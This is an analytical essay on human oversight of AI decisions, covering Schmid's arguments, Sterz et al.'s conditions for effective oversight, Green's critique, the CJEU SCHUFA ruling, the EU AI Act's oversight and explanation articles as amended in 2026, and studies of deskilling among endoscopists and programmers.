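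Schmid writes that people and AI should work together as "gleichberechtigte Partner" (partners with equal rights). Taken literally, this contradicts her rule that the final decision must always lie with a person. She probably means that each contributes something the other lacks, not that they have equal authority, since she goes on to describe their different strengths. Even so, the phrase is a poor choice for someone worried about automation bias, and "adviser" would fit her position better. Calling AI an equal partner encourages people to give its output as much weight as their own judgment, and suggests that it could share responsibility, which Schmid denies.

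### Understanding is one condition of four

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of a system effectively. They name four conditions, which are easy to apply to a loan officer:

- **Causal power:** she can change the outcome. A veto that her bank ignores by default does not count.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the case, the risk and her options to see when she should step in.
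- **Self-control:** she can keep her attention on the task and act on her decision, which is difficult when she is exhausted.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to prevent the harm that she is there to prevent.

Explanations improve overseers' epistemic access, and Schmid's correctable systems also give them some causal power, but neither does much about tiredness or motives. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a conflict of motives with a personnel manager who may have to guard against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people whom the system rates lower.

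They also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, though not necessarily legally liable. This matters for Schmid's claim that responsibility ultimately lies with the human being. A loan officer who has thirty seconds per file and cannot see the reasons for a score has little moral responsibility for an unfair refusal, even if her name is on it. More of the responsibility falls on the managers who designed her job.

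Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules make flawed systems look legitimate and shift the blame to the people operating them. In his view, explanations don't reliably solve this, because they can also increase people's trust in wrong advice. The problem persists. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

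Companies can also defend their use of AI by saying that a human makes the final decision. In 2025, a letter to Amazon's executives on behalf of 200 employees with disabilities alleged that staff were deciding on workplace accommodations based on AI processes that didn't meet the standards of US disability law. Amazon told Fortune (2025) that its AI makes no final decisions on accommodations. This hardly answers the complaint, which was about the basis for the staff's decisions.

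Green's objection weakens a rule that requires only that a person decide. It does less damage to Schmid's full position, since she asks for more than a person's sign-off, and it gives no reason to let the machine decide alone. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on their oversight. An employer could get some of this evidence by planting biased recommendations among the real ones and counting how many its recruiters overrule. If they caught only one in ten, the employer could not honestly call their veto a safeguard.

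### When the score is the decision

European judges have had to decide whether a human decision at the end of a process is enough. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman called OQ in the court papers did not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

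The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The credit agency SCHUFA's position was, in effect, that it only supplied information, but the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the credit score is too low. The judges held that calculating a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, even though another company formally decides on the loan.

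The judges reasoned that people would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency would not have to explain a score when it had not made the decision, and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it. They based their ruling on the effect of the score, not on what bank staff understood. The case still fits Schmid's argument well, because an official who sees a score without the reasons for it has little basis for disagreeing with it.

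The ruling does not ban credit scores. A company may still make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards permits them or if the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's view and to contest the decision. Green's problem applies here too, since the human who intervenes may also defer to the score.

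The judges did not say how often a bank must depart from a score before the decision counts as its own. Frequent agreement alone would not prove that the staff had stopped making the decisions, because a good score will often be right. A bank would have a better case if its files showed that staff weighed facts the score left out and sometimes granted a loan because of them.

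## The EU AI Act and generative AI

The SCHUFA ruling applied data protection law, which protects people from decisions that no person really makes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers cases in which a person decides but relies on a machine, and sets out what that person must be able to understand and do. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, so banks, employers and hospitals don't have to meet them yet.

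Schmid favours regulation in general terms, as her account of the 2019 requirements shows. The summary of her interview in Venture AI Podcast's *Haben wir mit KI die Büchse der Pandora geöffnet?* ("Have we opened Pandora's box with AI?") lists the need for broad debate and political regulation as a takeaway. She also contributed to a July 2025 collection by the Science Media Center on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. But her 2025 chapter discusses the 2019 guidelines and not the Act's articles, so she does not make the comparison with those articles herself.

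### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act because of its use, or because it is a product regulated by product safety law or part of one. Annex III lists the sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The annex also includes systems that help judges research the facts and the law and apply the law to a case. Diagnostic software is usually high-risk because it is regulated as a medical device.

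The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision. This is very close to Schmid's rule, though a preamble only guides how the articles are interpreted and doesn't create a duty of its own. The Act contains no similar statement about hiring or lending.

### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations that use the system. The provider, which develops or sells it, must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output.

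This is probably less than Schmid wants. Suppose a credit model comes with a manual that gives its error rate, describes the borrowers the provider tested it on and explains that a score below 40 means a high risk of default. The bank can interpret a score of 38 in the sense of knowing what it means, but the loan officer still can't see why this applicant got it, which Schmid thinks the officer needs to know. A court might read the article more strictly, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on it.

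Article 14 is about the people who do the overseeing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with whatever interpretation tools are available
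- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Schmid's rule is stricter than Article 14 because she wants a person to make every final decision. Under Article 14, a bank could let an AI system refuse loans automatically while an employee monitors it and reverses some refusals, though data protection law would limit this practice.

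Article 14's wording on automation bias is also weak, since the AI's advice in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment swayed even people who distrusted it. Schmid wants the interface to counteract the bias, for instance by having the person decide first. Article 14 allows this, and its requirement for effective oversight may even favour it. But a provider that merely put a warning on the screen could claim to have done what the article requires on automation bias.

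In other respects the Act goes further than Schmid. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by picking a face out of camera footage, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Schmid asks for only one person. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for the police and border control.

The Act is also more specific about who must do what. The provider must build in the means of oversight or tell the deployer which measures to take. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers who use a high-risk system in decisions about people must also tell those people, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and Schmid wants this too.

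### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

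OQ could invoke data protection law only because SCHUFA's score in effect decided her case. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation even if a loan officer carefully weighed the score against other facts. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published the more sceptical view that the new right may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the older right under data protection law.

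The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A diagnostic system normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis usually cannot rely on Article 86 and depends on what her doctor can tell her.

For loan applicants, the article may require more than Schmid does. Her sentence about borrowing 10,000 euros less explains neither the system's role nor what else counted against the applicant. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the bank's formula subtracts points for age, the bank would have to tell the applicant that too. But the bank can only pass on what it knows, so if the provider's manual is vague, the applicant's explanation will be vague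 as well.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment changed the dates for high-risk systems but did not change the text of Articles 13, 14 and 86.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | In force since February 2025, weaker since 27 July 2026 |
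| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for hiring, credit and courts | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 (explanation) | In force since 2 August 2026, but with unclear effect |
| Article 50 (disclosure of AI-generated content) | In force since 2 August 2026 |

One reason for the delay is that companies don't yet have the technical standards that would set out how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

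Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), announced that the right in Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not move that date. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that determine this don't apply until December 2027. Until then, someone refused a bank loan can probably rely more safely on data protection law.

Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after the new dates. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider may keep selling copies of the same model. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the oversight duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. If retraining a model on its users' corrections counted as a significant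 change, companies would have a reason not to build the correctable systems that Schmid recommends.

The Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for medical devices and some other products if product safety law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2027. The Act's final requirements are therefore still undecided in medicine, the field where Schmid has developed her argument most fully.

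The amendment also changed the duty on AI literacy, which already applies. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers wanted to spare companies, especially small ones, the burden of the earlier duty. The law now gives less support to Schmid's argument, which depends on overseers having that knowledge.

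Another change may help with fairness by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An employer could use this to check a system's scores for discrimination across hundreds of applicants, but the new provision doesn't require employers to do so.

### Who checks generated content

A chatbot is not high-risk in itself, but it can become so if someone uses it for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. Under Article 25, an employer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants may count as the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, that employer would have to build in human oversight, even though it probably cannot inspect how the model works. The chatbot's original provider would have to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

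Schmid thinks people should also check what generative AI produces, but partly for a different reason. Developers can test a classifier on labelled data, but a generated report usually has no single right version to compare it with, and Schmid writes that no established method can judge the quality of generated content automatically. Researchers compare the output with a given text or ask people to rate it. In a study she cites, teachers rated essays by GPT-4 higher than essays by school students, without knowing who had written which. But a reader can't learn from an average rating whether a particular essay contains an invented quotation. Schmid concludes that responsibility for examining and correcting generated content lies "allein beim Menschen" (with people alone).

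Her premise is too broad, because software can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and programmers routinely run automatic tests on code. Someone still has to check that the program proved the right statement or that the tests cover the important cases, but this is much less work than checking every line. Schmid's claim is more convincing for a doctor's letter or a summary of a court case, where a single wrong detail can matter and no program can reliably find it.

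Her conclusion is also too broad. If no machine can check a text, a person has to, but that doesn't necessarily make this person solely responsible for the errors. The company that built a model prone to inventing sources has contributed to them. Schmid herself accepts shared responsibility in aviation, and the Act has placed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

The Act also relies on people to check generated text. According to the European Commission, anyone who publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest has had to disclose that it is AI-generated since August 2026, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An editor who takes that responsibility seriously has a good reason to read closely, but the exception may still apply if the editor only skims the text.

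Explanations give little help to people checking generated text, because researchers developed most explanation methods for classifiers. Schmid writes that comparable work on generative AI is only beginning. She mentions retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant information and bases its text on it. This is meant to reduce false statements, and if the system shows its sources, readers can check the text against them. Some models also write out their reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

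### Expertise and how people lose it

Without a reliable explanation, a reader has to judge the text from her own knowledge. Schmid's second condition for oversight, subject expertise and a basic understanding of AI, is therefore especially important for generative AI.

An example from Schmid's chapter shows why a person checking AI output needs to know about both the subject and AI. A program translated this sentence into German: "The cleaner hates the developer because she always leaves the room dirty." The program made the developer a man, so in the German version "she" could refer only to the cleaner, who now hated the developer because of her own mess. The German sentence is fluent and grammatical, so a reader has to know both languages and compare the two versions to notice the error. The reader will find it sooner if they also know that such models pick up stereotypes about who does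 which job. Training in AI literacy under Article 4 could teach them about these stereotypes, but not the languages.

Schmid worries that using AI will erode this expertise. According to bidt, she said in her lecture for adult education centres that delegating too much makes people less aware of quality and less willing to make an effort in the long run. She called for tools that help people keep their problem-solving and assessment skills. Her lecture of 28 October 2026 took up the same danger. According to bidt's announcement, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Bildung* ("Artificial intelligence and education"), the lecture was to show how the design and use of AI systems can counteract that danger.

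Some of the best evidence that skills can fade comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared examinations done without AI after its introduction with examinations from the three months before. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after it (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

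These were experienced doctors, and the change took only months. If the drop was real, it may have been more a matter of attention than knowledge, since people who expect a machine to mark the polyps may search less carefully. But the researchers didn't assign some centres to work without AI throughout, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. The study measured how well doctors did when the AI was off, not how often they caught its mistakes. The two are related, because a doctor can find a polyp that the software has missed only by looking for it herself. In the earlier example, a doctor corrected 20 of a system's 50 errors. If she corrected a fifth fewer, in line with the fall in the detection rate in Poland, she would correct 16.

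A study of programmers is more reassuring at first sight. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. If checking had collapsed, one would expect more faulty changes to get through and be reversed later.

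If a team reverses 2 of every 100 changes, though, doubling its output from 100 changes to 200 still doubles the number of reversals to 4. Reversals also include only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing, so they would miss code that works but that nobody on the team understands. And because the figures measure what developers and AI achieve together, they could stay good for a long time while the developers' own skills declined, just as the Polish doctors' loss of skill became visible only in examinations without the software.

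A better test of Schmid's warning would be to plant errors in AI output at regular intervals over a period of months and count how many the same people catch each time. The test should include beginners, because both studies followed people already doing the job, and someone who has never learned to program without AI has no earlier skill level to compare with. bidt's pAIrProg project examines how prior knowledge affects people's performance and trust when they write code with AI.
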